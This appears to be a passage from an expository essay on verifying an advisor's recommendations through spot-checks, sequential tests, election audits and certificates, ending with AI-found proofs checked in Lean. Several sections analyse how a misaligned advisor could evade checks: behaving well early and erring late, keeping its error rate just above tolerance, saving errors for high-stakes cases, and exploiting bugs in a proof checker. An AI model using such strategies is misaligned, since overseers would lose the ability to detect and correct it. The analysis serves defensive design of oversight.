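In 2001, Philippe Golle and Ilya Mironov proposed a way to spot-check a search for one rare value. A supervisor knows the output of a scrambling function and wants to find the input that produced it, so she divides the possible inputs among many workers. Only one worker's share contains the answer, so a worker that does nothing and reports "not found" will almost certainly be right. To catch such workers, the supervisor picks k inputs from each worker's share, computes their outputs herself and adds these to the list of outputs that the worker must look for. The worker can't tell the planted outputs from the real one. If it skips a share x of its inputs, it finds all the planted ones with probability (1 − x)^k, as in the manager's formula. With ten planted outputs, which take ten computations to prepare, the supervisor has a 99.9 percent chance of catching a worker that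 skips half its inputs.

Spot-checks can also show whether a storage company still has its customers' files. The company might delete data that customers rarely open and sell the space again, or it might hide an accidental loss to protect its reputation. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007) designed a method for customers who no longer have their own copy, in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*. Before uploading a file, the customer divides it into blocks and computes a short tag for each. Later she names some blocks at random. The company's server has to combine those blocks and their tags into a short proof, which she can verify using a small amount of data she kept. The server cannot produce a valid proof without the blocks she named, unless it guesses the missing ones.

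If 1 percent of the blocks in a 10,000-block file are lost, a random sample of 460 blocks detects the loss with a probability above 99 percent. The customer needs a sample of about the same size for a much larger file. In a longer version of the paper, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese and colleagues report that checking a 64-megabyte file took about 0.4 seconds with sampling and 1.8 seconds without it.

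The method discourages deleting data for profit, since the company can't free much space without getting caught. But changing a single bit can make an encrypted file unreadable, and checking 460 of 10,000 blocks finds a single damaged one less than 5 percent of the time. Ateniese and colleagues therefore encode the file so that its owner can repair small amounts of damage, which forces an attacker to destroy many blocks. They assume the attacker knows the checking policy and uses it to decide how much to destroy. An attack succeeds only if it does lasting damage and escapes detection, so the attacker faces the same kind of choice as the manager's advisor.

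### When one recommendation carries the whole stake

A single damaged block is a case of concentrated stakes. Suppose one of the manager's 1,000 settings controls a valve, and a bad value for it would flood the plant, causing a loss of 10,000. Errors in the other settings are harmless. Only the advisor knows which setting controls the valve.

The advisor now needs to make only one error, and k random checks catch it with probability k/N. Ten checks reduce the expected loss from 10,000 to 9,900, and 61 checks reduce it to 9,390. Each check costs 1 and removes 10 of expected loss, for a net gain of 9, the same as for a single decision. The manager should therefore check all 1,000 settings, at a cost of 1,000. Rejecting the whole batch when a check finds an error no longer helps, because the batch contains no other errors.

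The danger here depends on the advisor knowing which setting controls the valve. If it didn't know, it would have to make many settings bad to have a good chance of hitting the right one. With m bad settings, the expected loss would be 10,000 × (m/N)(1 − m/N)^k, the same as when the stakes were spread evenly and only the harm counted. With 61 checks, the expected loss would again be at most about 60.

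If the manager knows which setting controls the valve, she can simply check that one. More generally, suppose she knows how much she would lose from a bad setting on each machine, and call this loss H_i for machine i. If she checks machine i with probability p_i, a single error there causes an expected loss of (1 − p_i)H_i. To keep this at or below some limit λ for every machine, she should set

p_i = max(0, 1 − λ/H_i).

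Suppose that ten machines have stakes of 505 and the other 990 have stakes of 5, for a total of 10,000. With λ = 5, she checks each of the ten high-stakes machines with probability 0.99 and never checks the others. She makes about ten checks on average, and her expected loss from any single error is at most 5. But the advisor could choose bad settings for all 990 unchecked machines without being caught, and she would lose 4,950.

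A rule that Aslam and colleagues devised for elections also protects against many small errors. In the manager's case, it amounts to checking each machine independently with probability

p_i = 1 − exp(−H_i/w),

where w is a constant that she chooses. The chance of missing a set of errors with a total stake of E is then exp(−E/w), however the advisor divides that total among machines. The expected loss E × exp(−E/w) is greatest when E equals w, so it never exceeds w/e.

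With w at about 94, the manager makes 61 checks on average. She almost always checks the ten dangerous machines, and she checks each of the others about 5 percent of the time. Her expected loss is at most about 35. If she instead spread 61 checks evenly, the advisor would make all ten dangerous settings bad and escape detection 53 percent of the time, so her expected loss would be about 2,700.

Aslam and colleagues tested the rule on precinct sizes from a 2004 congressional race in Ohio, where 640 precincts had between 132 and 1,637 votes each. They assumed a winning margin of 1 percent and an attacker who dares to switch at most a fifth of the votes in any precinct. If the precincts were equal in size, the attacker would have to corrupt at least 16 of them to change the result, and a random sample of 93 would include at least one corrupted precinct 92 percent of the time. With the real sizes,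 corrupting the seven largest is enough, and a random sample of 93 includes at least one of those only 67 percent of the time. Getting back to 92 percent would take a sample of 193 precincts and about 95,000 votes if all precincts were equally likely to be chosen, or about 93 precincts and 51,000 votes if larger ones were chosen more often.

Both rules require an upper limit on the harm that each error could do, and the manager can't rely on the advisor to supply it. The Ohio calculation bases its limits on the number of votes in each precinct and the assumption that an attacker would switch at most a fifth of them. If an attacker switched half the votes in a precinct, the 92 percent figure would no longer hold. Financial auditors similarly select accounts in proportion to their recorded value, so they can't select an account that the company left out of its books.

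### Election audits that stop early

Auditors can avoid very unequal stakes by checking individual ballots instead of whole precincts. One ballot can change the margin between two candidates by at most two votes, so an attacker has to alter many ballots to reverse a clear result. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes audits that use this fact. In a *risk-limiting audit*, auditors check randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong enough evidence for the reported result. If the evidence stays weak, they count every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full count when the reported winner lost, whether through software error or deliberate fraud.

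In the simplest version, auditors draw ballots at random and keep a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the reported winner received 60 percent of the vote. The auditors multiply the score by 1.18 for each ballot that favours the winner and by 0.82 for each ballot that favours someone else. They accept the result when the score passes 9.9 and order a full count if it falls below 0.011. Fourteen ballots in a row for the winner would be enough to accept the result.

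If the race was a tie, half the ballots multiply the score by 1.18 and half by 0.82, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, which has at most about a one in ten chance of growing tenfold. The chance is even smaller if the reported winner actually lost, so the procedure has a risk limit of 10 percent. If the reported winner did receive about 60 percent of the vote, the score tends to rise and the audit usually ends quickly.

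The number of ballots auditors need to check depends mainly on the margin of victory. On average, they need 120 ballots to confirm a winner with 60 percent of the vote, 480 for one with 55 percent and 3,860 for one with 52 percent. Lindeman and Stark calculate that auditors could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California by checking about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots cast.

In close races, auditors can check fewer ballots if they know how the machines read each one, because they can then look for individual errors. At a 10 percent risk limit, they can stop after 4.8/m ballots if they find no errors, where m is the margin as a share of all ballots cast. For a margin of 5 percent, this is 96 ballots. They have to check another 28 if a machine missed one vote for a losing candidate, and another 140 if it gave the winner one vote meant for a losing candidate. In the 2011 mayoral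 race in Merced, California, which had a margin of 2.7 percent, auditors checked 198 of 7,120 ballots and found no errors.

As *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) explains, halving the margin roughly quadruples the sample in the first kind of audit. In audits that compare hand counts of whole batches with machine counts, it only doubles the sample, but the number of ballots to count is also proportional to the average batch size. For example, in Georgia's audit of the November 2026 elections, auditors hand-counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots to check 20 contests at a 5 percent risk limit, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026).

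Texas began its first mandatory statewide risk-limiting audit in the same month. Radcliffe (2026), in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, reports that officials selected the ballots by rolling 20 ten-sided dice in public. The Senate race had a margin of 12 percentage points, and by Lindeman and Stark's figures a few hundred randomly chosen ballots would be strong evidence for the result, though some critics objected that an audit should count every vote.

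The reliability of the paper records is a more serious concern. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots. It must also be impossible to predict which ballots the auditors will examine. Dice help because nobody can know the result in advance and observers can watch the roll.

Election officials respond to a bad sample by counting every ballot, because they have no default and somebody has to take office. The manager could likewise respond to a failure by checking all 1,000 settings and using the good ones. If the advisor had made every setting bad, she would lose 1,000 this way, compared with about 10 if she rejected the batch. But if an aligned advisor had made one honest mistake, a full check would still leave her with 8,990, while rejecting the batch would leave her with nothing.

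## Dismissing an advisor once it is caught in an error

The manager can reject a batch only if she hasn't used it yet. Often recommendations arrive one at a time, and she has to act on each immediately. Suppose she will receive 10,000 settings this way, and a bad one loses 100 through wear that nobody notices without a check. A check still costs 1, but she makes it after the setting is in use, too late to prevent the loss. If the setting fails the check, she can dismiss the advisor and leave the machine alone from then on.

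The decision-maker checks each recommendation with probability q, tossing a weighted coin each time to decide. The advisor may know q and the results of all earlier checks, but not how the next toss will land. We assume for now that an aligned advisor never errs, so one error is enough to justify dismissal.

Number the advisor's errors in the order it makes them. The second can happen only if the first escaped a check, which has probability 1 − q. The third can happen only if the first two both escaped, which has probability (1 − q)², and so on. The expected number of errors, including the one she catches, is therefore at most

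1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … = 1/q.

If a manager checks a random tenth of the recommendations and dismisses the advisor at the first error she finds, she can expect at most ten errors. An advisor that gives 9,000 good recommendations before its first error still has a one-in-ten chance of being caught each time it errs, so waiting doesn't help it. But if she halves the checking rate after a long clean record, the advisor can wait until then and make 20 errors on average before it is caught.

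Over T decisions, she pays up to qcT for checks and loses up to h/q to errors. The sum, qcT + h/q, is lowest when

q = √(h/(cT)),

and it then equals 2√(hcT). With h = 100, c = 1 and T = 10,000, she should check 10 percent of recommendations. She pays 1,000 for checks and loses at most 1,000 on average to errors, for a total of 2,000, or 0.2 per decision.

| Decisions | Share checked | Highest expected cost | Cost per decision |
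|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 200 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 20,000 | 0.02 |

With a hundred times as many decisions, she loses only ten times as much. If a good setting gains 10, her best case over 10,000 decisions is 99,000, compared with 100,000 if she never checks. Her worst case is about −2,000, compared with −1,000,000. An advisor can cause this worst case by recommending harmless but useless settings almost to the end, so that nearly all the checks reduce her payoff, and then recommending only bad settings.

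Dismissing the advisor protects her less than rejecting a batch does, because she can't take back the settings she has already used. For 1,000 settings with stakes of 10, the worst case is −200 with dismissal, compared with about −121 under the batch rule when good settings did not make up for bad ones.

### When to check

Checking first and then stopping makes sense when there is no adversary. *The Price of Knowledge*, by Schur, Lago and Fiez, studies a learner that chooses repeatedly among actions with random rewards and pays each time it observes a reward. The paper shows that the learner can do as well as possible by making all its observations in a first phase and then committing to a single action. But if a manager checked a misaligned advisor's first 1,000 recommendations and then stopped, the advisor could behave well for those 1,000 and make the next 9,000 settings bad, for a loss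 of 900,000.

She should instead check more often towards the end. Let V be the most she can expect to lose over the decisions that remain after the current one. Dismissing the advisor now saves her V. If she checks with probability h/V, an error loses her h but also saves her h in expectation, so the advisor does no more harm by erring now than by waiting. Each additional decision then adds only the expected loss from checking, hc/V. Working backwards from the last decision gives a total expected loss of about √(h² + 2hcT), which is 1,420 in the example instead of 2,000.

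Under this rule the manager checks 7 percent of recommendations at the start, 22 percent when 1,000 decisions remain and 58 percent when 100 remain. Early on, dismissing the advisor prevents so much later harm that even a small chance of dismissal offsets the harm from an error. No rule that follows the advisor until it fails a check can guarantee a lower cost, because a misaligned advisor can err at random with probability c/V, which makes the manager's expected cost the same however often she checks.

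The person being advised can't replace checks with a long record of reports that look good. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a proof that compares two worlds in which all the free or cheap signals look the same but success and failure are swapped. A learner that buys no verification sees the same record in both worlds, so whatever policy it chooses will succeed at most half the time in at least one of them.

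### Several advisors and paid feedback

Computer scientists study a more general version of the manager's problem under the name *label-efficient prediction*. A forecaster makes a series of predictions using advice from N experts, and sees the right answer, or *label*, only when it asks for it. *Some Label Efficient Learning Results* (Helmbold and Panizza, 1997) assumes that one expert is never wrong, though the forecaster doesn't know which.

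Their simplest method follows the majority of the experts not yet caught in an error. When these experts disagree, it checks the correct label with probability p. If the check shows that the majority was wrong, the method drops at least half of the remaining experts. With N experts, this can happen at most log₂ N times, and the method makes on average at most 1/p − 1 unchecked mistakes before each drop. The expected total is therefore at most (1/p − 1) log₂ N unchecked mistakes. With two experts, this bound is 1/p − 1, which is the manager's 1/q minus the one error she catches. With 1,024 experts and p = 0.1, it is 90.

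Helmbold and Panizza also explain why the forecaster has to choose at random when to ask. If it followed a fixed rule, an opponent could arrange for the majority to be wrong whenever the forecaster didn't ask and right whenever it did.

A square root also appears in a problem called *apple tasting*. A learner must taste each apple or throw it away, and finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. Suppose every apple of one unknown variety is rotten and all others are good. The learner can taste everything until it meets a rotten apple, so it makes only one mistake. Now suppose only one unknown variety is good. To find it, the learner has to keep tasting apples that are probably rotten. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the number of mistakes then grows with the square root of the number of apples. The manager has to buy checks because the damage from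 bad settings is hidden. If bad settings visibly wrecked the machine, she would be in the first situation and could dismiss the advisor after one error without buying any checks.

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, drop the assumption that one expert is perfect. They measure the forecaster's *regret*, which is its total loss minus the loss of the single expert that turns out best. Suppose that each prediction loses between 0 and 1, and that the forecaster may buy m labels in n rounds. It can then keep its expected regret to at most

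n√(2 ln N/m).

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) give a matching lower bound in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*. Even with two possible predictions, every forecaster has regret of at least 0.14n/√m on some sequence. With n = 10,000 rounds and m = 1,000 labels, the worst-case regret is therefore between 44 and 372. If one of two experts were perfect, the forecaster would make at most nine unchecked mistakes with the same number of labels.

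Noisy comparisons need more labels because a single error is no longer conclusive. The proof of the lower bound uses a slightly biased coin, and the forecaster doesn't know which side is likelier. With 1,000 labels, the proof sets the chance of heads at either 50.8 or 49.2 percent. Always predicting the likelier side is still wrong almost half the time, so one wrong prediction is hardly any evidence against that strategy. After 1,000 labels, the forecaster still has at least a 28 percent chance of favouring the wrong side, which lowers its accuracy by 1.6 percentage points in every round. Detecting a bias half as large would take about four times as many labels.

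When each label has a price, the best number of labels to buy grows with n^(2/3), and so does the total cost. With the manager's figures of 100 per mistake and 1 per label, the upper bound for two experts over 10,000 rounds is about 21,000, compared with 2,000 when one error was decisive. The cost per decision still falls as the number of decisions grows, but more slowly, by a factor of 4.6 instead of 10 for a hundredfold increase.

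Seldin and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, reach the same rate in a setting where the learner chooses among N actions and pays c for each reward it observes, including rewards of actions it did not take. Apart from a constant, their bound on regret is

(cN ln N)^(1/3) T^(2/3),

plus a smaller term that grows with √T. They prove that no method can do better in the worst case, except possibly in the logarithmic factors. The cost rises further if the best action depends on the type of case. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) extends the lower bound to d separate types, which multiplies its main term by the cube root of d. If an advisor could be reliable on some of eight types of machine and unreliable on others, for example, that term would double.

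These bounds describe the hardest cases, and a forecaster can often manage with fewer labels. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) reports simulations with 225 experts and 50,000 rounds. A forecaster that adjusted how often it requested labels did so in only a small share of the rounds, and its regret was slightly higher than that of one that requested every label.

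It also helps if a check reveals the best action before the choice is made. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) proves that with k such queries in T rounds, regret is at most on the order of T²/k² when that is smaller than the usual T/√k. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 1,000 queries in 10,000 rounds lower the bound from 316 to 100.

### Honest mistakes

Even an aligned advisor will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that 2 percent of its settings are bad by accident and the manager checks a tenth of them. She will find an error about once in 500 decisions, so if she dismisses the advisor at the first error she finds, she will almost certainly do so long before the 10,000th decision. Each decision with this advisor is worth an average of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8 before the cost of checks, so if she had to do without it from then on, she would lose more than 70,000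 on average.

She therefore has to tolerate some errors and dismiss the advisor only if it errs too often. Suppose she wants to tell an error rate of 4 percent from one of 2 percent. She can use the *sequential probability ratio test*, which *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced for data that arrive one observation at a time. She keeps a score, starting at 1, of how many times more likely her results are if the error rate is 4 percent than if it is 2 percent. Each error she finds multiplies the score by 0.04/0.02, or 2. Each check that finds no error multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. She dismisses the advisor when the score reaches 20. Wald's test also has a lower limit for accepting the smaller rate, but she leaves it out because she has to keep checking the advisor.

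If the advisor's true error rate is 2 percent, the average multiplier is 1, as it was for the election auditors' score in a tied race. The score therefore has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the advisor stays.

If the true rate is 4 percent, the logarithm of the score rises on average by

0.04 ln 2 + 0.96 ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ 0.0079

per check. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3, which takes about 380 checks. At q = 0.1 that means 3,800 decisions, during which the advisor makes 76 more errors than an aligned one would. These lose 7,600, compared with 1,000 when one error was decisive.

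The manager can reduce her total loss by checking more often. Over 10,000 decisions, her combined loss from checks and extra errors is about 8,600 if she checks 10 percent of the settings, and about 5,500 if she checks 28 percent.

The manager can't greatly reduce the average number of checks she needs by choosing a different test. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, among all tests for deciding between two given rates with the same chances of error, Wald's needs the fewest observations on average. An ordinary significance test would be unsafe if she looked at the result after every check. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps looking at an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. A manager who did this would in time dismiss every aligned advisor.

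Zhou and colleagues build on Wald's test to audit AI systems. Auditors often examine only 10 to 50 cases, and they choose each case after seeing the earlier results. The proposed scores limit false alarms even if the auditor chooses the cases freely and stops at any time. Some audits in their experiments reached a conclusion after only 20 cases. Finding a type of case on which the system does badly proves that it has a weakness, but a system that passes may have weaknesses that the auditor's search would never find. Similarly, a high score gives the manager a good reason to dismiss the advisor, but a low score doesn't prove that the advisor is aligned.

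Doctors' records also include bad outcomes that are nobody's fault, since some patients die even under the best care. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential probability ratio test*, Spiegelhalter and colleagues showed that the test could have helped identify Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered his patients, much earlier.

### Hiding among the honest mistakes

Unlike Shipman, a misaligned advisor might try to beat a statistical test. If it knows that the manager tolerates an error rate of 2 percent, it can choose a rate just above that. In the table below, the manager checks a tenth of the settings and uses the test best suited to the rate the advisor has chosen.

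| Advisor's error rate | Checks needed, on average | Decisions before dismissal | Errors beyond the honest 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 36 | 360 | 28 |
| 4% | 380 | 3,800 | 76 |
| 3% | 1,350 | 13,500 | 135 |
| 2.5% | 5,100 | 51,000 | 250 |

Halving the excess error rate roughly quadruples the number of checks the manager needs, so the advisor makes about twice as many extra errors before she dismisses it. If enough decisions remain, it does the most harm by erring only slightly more often than an aligned advisor. Similarly, the adversary in the theorems on noisy experts can choose a difference so small that it takes the whole period to detect, which is why the loss grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T.

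In practice, the manager doesn't know which error rate to test for. If she tests for 4 percent and the advisor errs 2.5 percent of the time, its score tends to fall, and she has at most about a 30 percent chance of ever dismissing it. Over a million decisions, the advisor could make 5,000 extra errors and cost her 500,000.

Good behaviour now offsets later errors, because each clean check lowers the advisor's score. It had no such effect when any error led to dismissal. After 340 clean checks, the score is about 1/1,100. If the advisor then starts to make every setting bad, the manager has to find 15 errors before the score reaches 20, compared with five for a new advisor. At q = 0.1, this takes about 150 bad settings instead of 50.

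She can prevent this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so that an old record can't offset recent errors. Zhou and colleagues also include versions of their test designed to detect a point at which behaviour changed. But each reset gives an aligned advisor another chance to reach 20 through bad luck, so she would have to raise the limit for dismissal.

Some tests of AI systems include the tolerance explicitly. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) gives the same prompts to an original model and a second one, scores both sets of answers and bets that the scores differ by more than a chosen amount. It raises an alarm when the winnings from these bets pass a limit. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) also tests whether a system is fair to within a tolerance. A tolerance avoids alarms over trivial differences,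 but the test will also miss any harm that falls within it.

An error count also leaves out how much each error matters. An aligned advisor might make mistakes on all kinds of settings, while a misaligned one could make just as many but save them for the settings that matter most. Both would get the same result on the manager's test. She could weight each error by the harm it does, but only if she can judge that harm without the advisor's help.

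### What dismissal requires

Dismissal limits the harm only if the manager has a better alternative. In the first calculation she went back to the default payoff of 0, which does not depend on any advisor. But when honest mistakes are possible, the default may be worse than keeping a bad advisor. An advisor that errs 4 percent of the time is still worth 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 100 = 5.6 per decision, which is more than the default. She should dismiss it only if she can replace it with a better one, or if she fears that it will become much worse.

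She needs less tolerance for errors when a good replacement is easier to find. If she could switch without any loss to another advisor that errs 2 percent of the time, dismissing an aligned advisor by mistake would not hurt her, and she could go back to dismissing an advisor at its first error.

However, the replacement must not be misaligned in the same way. If she replaces an AI system with another copy of it, or with a model that has the same fault from its training, the count of errors starts again. If nine in ten of the available advisors were misaligned, she could expect to go through nine of them before finding an aligned one, and to suffer up to 90 errors with q = 0.1. If all of them were misaligned, the errors would never stop. Helmbold and Panizza's guarantee similarly requires at least one reliable expert.

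She also has to be able to act quickly on a failed check. If each result takes 50 decisions to arrive, the advisor can make up to 50 more errors after the one that is caught, so the bound rises from 10 errors to 60. Checks that miss some errors also delay dismissal. But the prospect of dismissal may deter some advisors from giving bad advice, which would keep her losses below these figures.

The bound of h/q on her loss holds only if no single error can cause a loss greater than h. If one setting controlled a valve that could flood the plant, as in the earlier example, the advisor could give good advice until that setting came up, then give bad advice that flooded the plant before she could dismiss it.

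## Answers that come with a certificate

A *certificate* is extra material supplied with an answer that lets anyone confirm the answer with much less work than finding it. Certificates can protect the manager even when a single bad setting could flood the plant, because she can check every recommendation instead of spot-checking a few, and a wrong answer has no valid certificate. She can tell the advisor exactly what she will check. The advisor gains nothing from knowing this, from building up a good record, or from saving its bad advice for the most dangerous machine.

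On her frontier, a certificate lowers c, the cost of a check. If g = h = 10 and c = 0.01, the pair V = (−c, g − c) is (−0.01, 9.99), almost at the corner (0, 10). The loss h doesn't appear in V, so V stays the same if a bad setting loses 10,000 instead of 10. Her degree of caution hardly matters either, because checking is now the best policy whenever the weight η she puts on the worst case is between 0.001 and 0.999.

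In the earlier example, only the advisor knew which of 1,000 settings controlled the valve, so the manager had to check all of them at a cost of 1,000. With certificates, she gets the same result at a cost of 10.

### Small examples

Suppose someone needs two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. If she tries dividing by the primes in order, she finds a factor on the 23rd division. If an advisor suggests 83 and 97, she can confirm the answer with one multiplication. But if the advisor replies that it found no factors, she learns nothing, because it may be withholding them.

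Certifying that an answer works is different from certifying that no better answer exists. Suppose a workshop earns 30 for each table and 20 for each chair. A table takes two planks and an hour of work, and a chair takes one plank and an hour. The workshop has 100 planks and 80 hours. The advisor recommends making 20 tables and 60 chairs, which would earn 1,800. We can check by addition that this plan uses exactly 100 planks and 80 hours, so it is feasible.

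To prove that it is also the best plan, the advisor supplies two multipliers, 10 for planks and 10 for hours. Any plan with x tables and y chairs must satisfy 2x + y ≤ 100 and x + y ≤ 80. Ten times the first inequality plus ten times the second gives

30x + 20y ≤ 1,800.

The left side is the profit, so no plan can earn more than 1,800. Problems with a linear goal and linear limits are called *linear programmes*, and the multipliers solve a companion problem called the *dual*. Every linear programme that has a best solution also has multipliers that prove it is the best. Less exact multipliers still give a bound. With 15 and 5, the same calculation shows that no plan can earn more than 1,900, so the recommended plan is within 100 of the best.

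A misaligned advisor might instead recommend 50 tables and no chairs. This plan is feasible but earns only 1,500, and no multipliers can prove it optimal. If the workshop already earns 1,500, the manager can protect her worst case by checking each plan's feasibility and profit and refusing any that doesn't earn more. A proof of optimality doesn't raise her worst case further, because the advisor can always withhold the better plan, but it does tell her whether to keep looking for one. For many problems, she would have to manage without such a proof. For example, anyone can check that a timetable has no clashes, but nobody knows a general form of short certificate showing that no clash-free timetable exists.

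### Programs that certify their own answers

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) argue in *Certifying Algorithms* that software for complex tasks should always supply certificates. A conventional program takes an input x and returns an answer y. A certifying program also returns a *witness* w. A separate and usually much simpler program, the *checker*, accepts the answer only if w proves that y is right for x.

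One of their examples amounts to dividing workers into two shifts so that no two who quarrel work together. If such a division exists, the division itself is the certificate. If none exists, the certificate is a closed chain of an odd number of workers, each of whom quarrels with the next. Workers along the chain would have to alternate between shifts, which is impossible with an odd number. The manager can confirm this without knowing how the program found the chain, or why such a chain always exists when no division works.

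Mehlhorn and Näher, who co-wrote the paper, took up the approach because of a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. The bug was in a program that tested whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines, and it was found only after years of intensive use, according to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*. When a program gives a witness with each answer, the user notices an error the first time it affects a result.

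McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms. They also prove that any deterministic program that has been formally proved correct has a certifying version that is slower by at most a constant factor. The construction is artificial, and for many problems nobody has yet found a practical certificate.

### Checking a matrix product

Sometimes an answer needs no extra material because a random test can confirm it with little computation. The standard example is Rūsiņš Freivalds's method for checking the product of two matrices. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the advisor reports a matrix C whose last entry is 51.

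The manager picks a vector r of random zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r and then A by the result, which avoids computing AB. She compares the final vector with C times r.

| r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

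Each round finds the error with probability one half, and with at least that probability for larger matrices. This is because, for any wrong entry of C, the mismatch in its row changes by the size of the error when the element of r that multiplies the entry changes from 0 to 1, so the mismatch can't be zero for both values.

A wrong product has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 independent rounds of Freivalds' check. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the textbook method takes a billion multiplications, while 20 rounds of the check take at most 60 million. Checking random entries would be far less reliable. If only one of the product's million entries is wrong, a sample of 100 finds it once in 10,000 attempts, whereas each round of Freivalds' check combines all the entries.

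After k rounds, the manager's expected loss from a false product is at most h/2^k, so one more round each time the stakes double keeps this bound the same. She must choose r after the advisor has reported C, because the advisor could easily find a false product that passes a fixed test. Casting out nines, for example, compares remainders after division by 9. It would accept 8,501 as the product of 83 and 97 because the correct answer, 8,051, leaves the same remainder.

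### Mathematics found by AI

Several mathematical results that AI systems found in 2026 came with certificates. The shortest certificate disproves the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps built from polynomials. If a certain determinant of such a map is a nonzero constant, the map never sends two different points that are sufficiently close to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map never sends any two different points to the same place, however far apart they are.

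The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) sets out the counterexample, found with Anthropic's Fable model, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. It consists of three formulas in three variables. The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). The third formula, for instance, is

2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃,

and for the second point it gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Confirming the rest takes a brief calculation, but finding the map by brute force would have been very unlikely. Tao counts 1,329 coefficients of the determinant that have to vanish, while a general polynomial of degree seven, the degree of the map, has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The certificate covers only what it proves: the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions, and the two-dimensional case remains open.

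A theorem about infinitely many cases usually needs a longer certificate. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that every step of a *formal proof* has been checked, generally by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 17 million lines long, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that there was no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

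Even so, the fastest checking program accepted the whole proof in three and a quarter minutes on a large computer, according to the *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter version proves the same five statements and that six checking programs accepted it.

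### What people still had to examine

Mathematicians could trust this proof without reading it, but they had to examine the statement, the definitions behind it, the axioms and the checking program.

The statement, which takes one line of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, is that if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Zeta has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value there of about −0.977. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the first formal statement that David Loeffler announced lacked the condition that s is not 1, and two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. If the assigned value had been 0, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe the work behind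 these definitions in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).

Other theorems rest on far more definitions. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups in 2026, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's statement means. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to AI-written Lean code, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all these definitions carefully.

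Buzzard also gives a misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An error like this is harmless, since a false statement has no valid proof. A misaligned advisor would look for an error that makes the statement easier to prove than the real theorem.

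A Lean proof could also assume what it was supposed to prove, by adding it as an axiom. *Palomar* (Tao, 2026), which announces a registry of checked Lean proofs, lists added axioms among the "cheats" that readers have to rule out. Rubinstein found that both versions of the Riemann proof use only Lean's three standard axioms.

Finally, people had to trust the checking program. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are good at finding bugs in Lean's checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a fear that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though he has not seen one do so without being asked.

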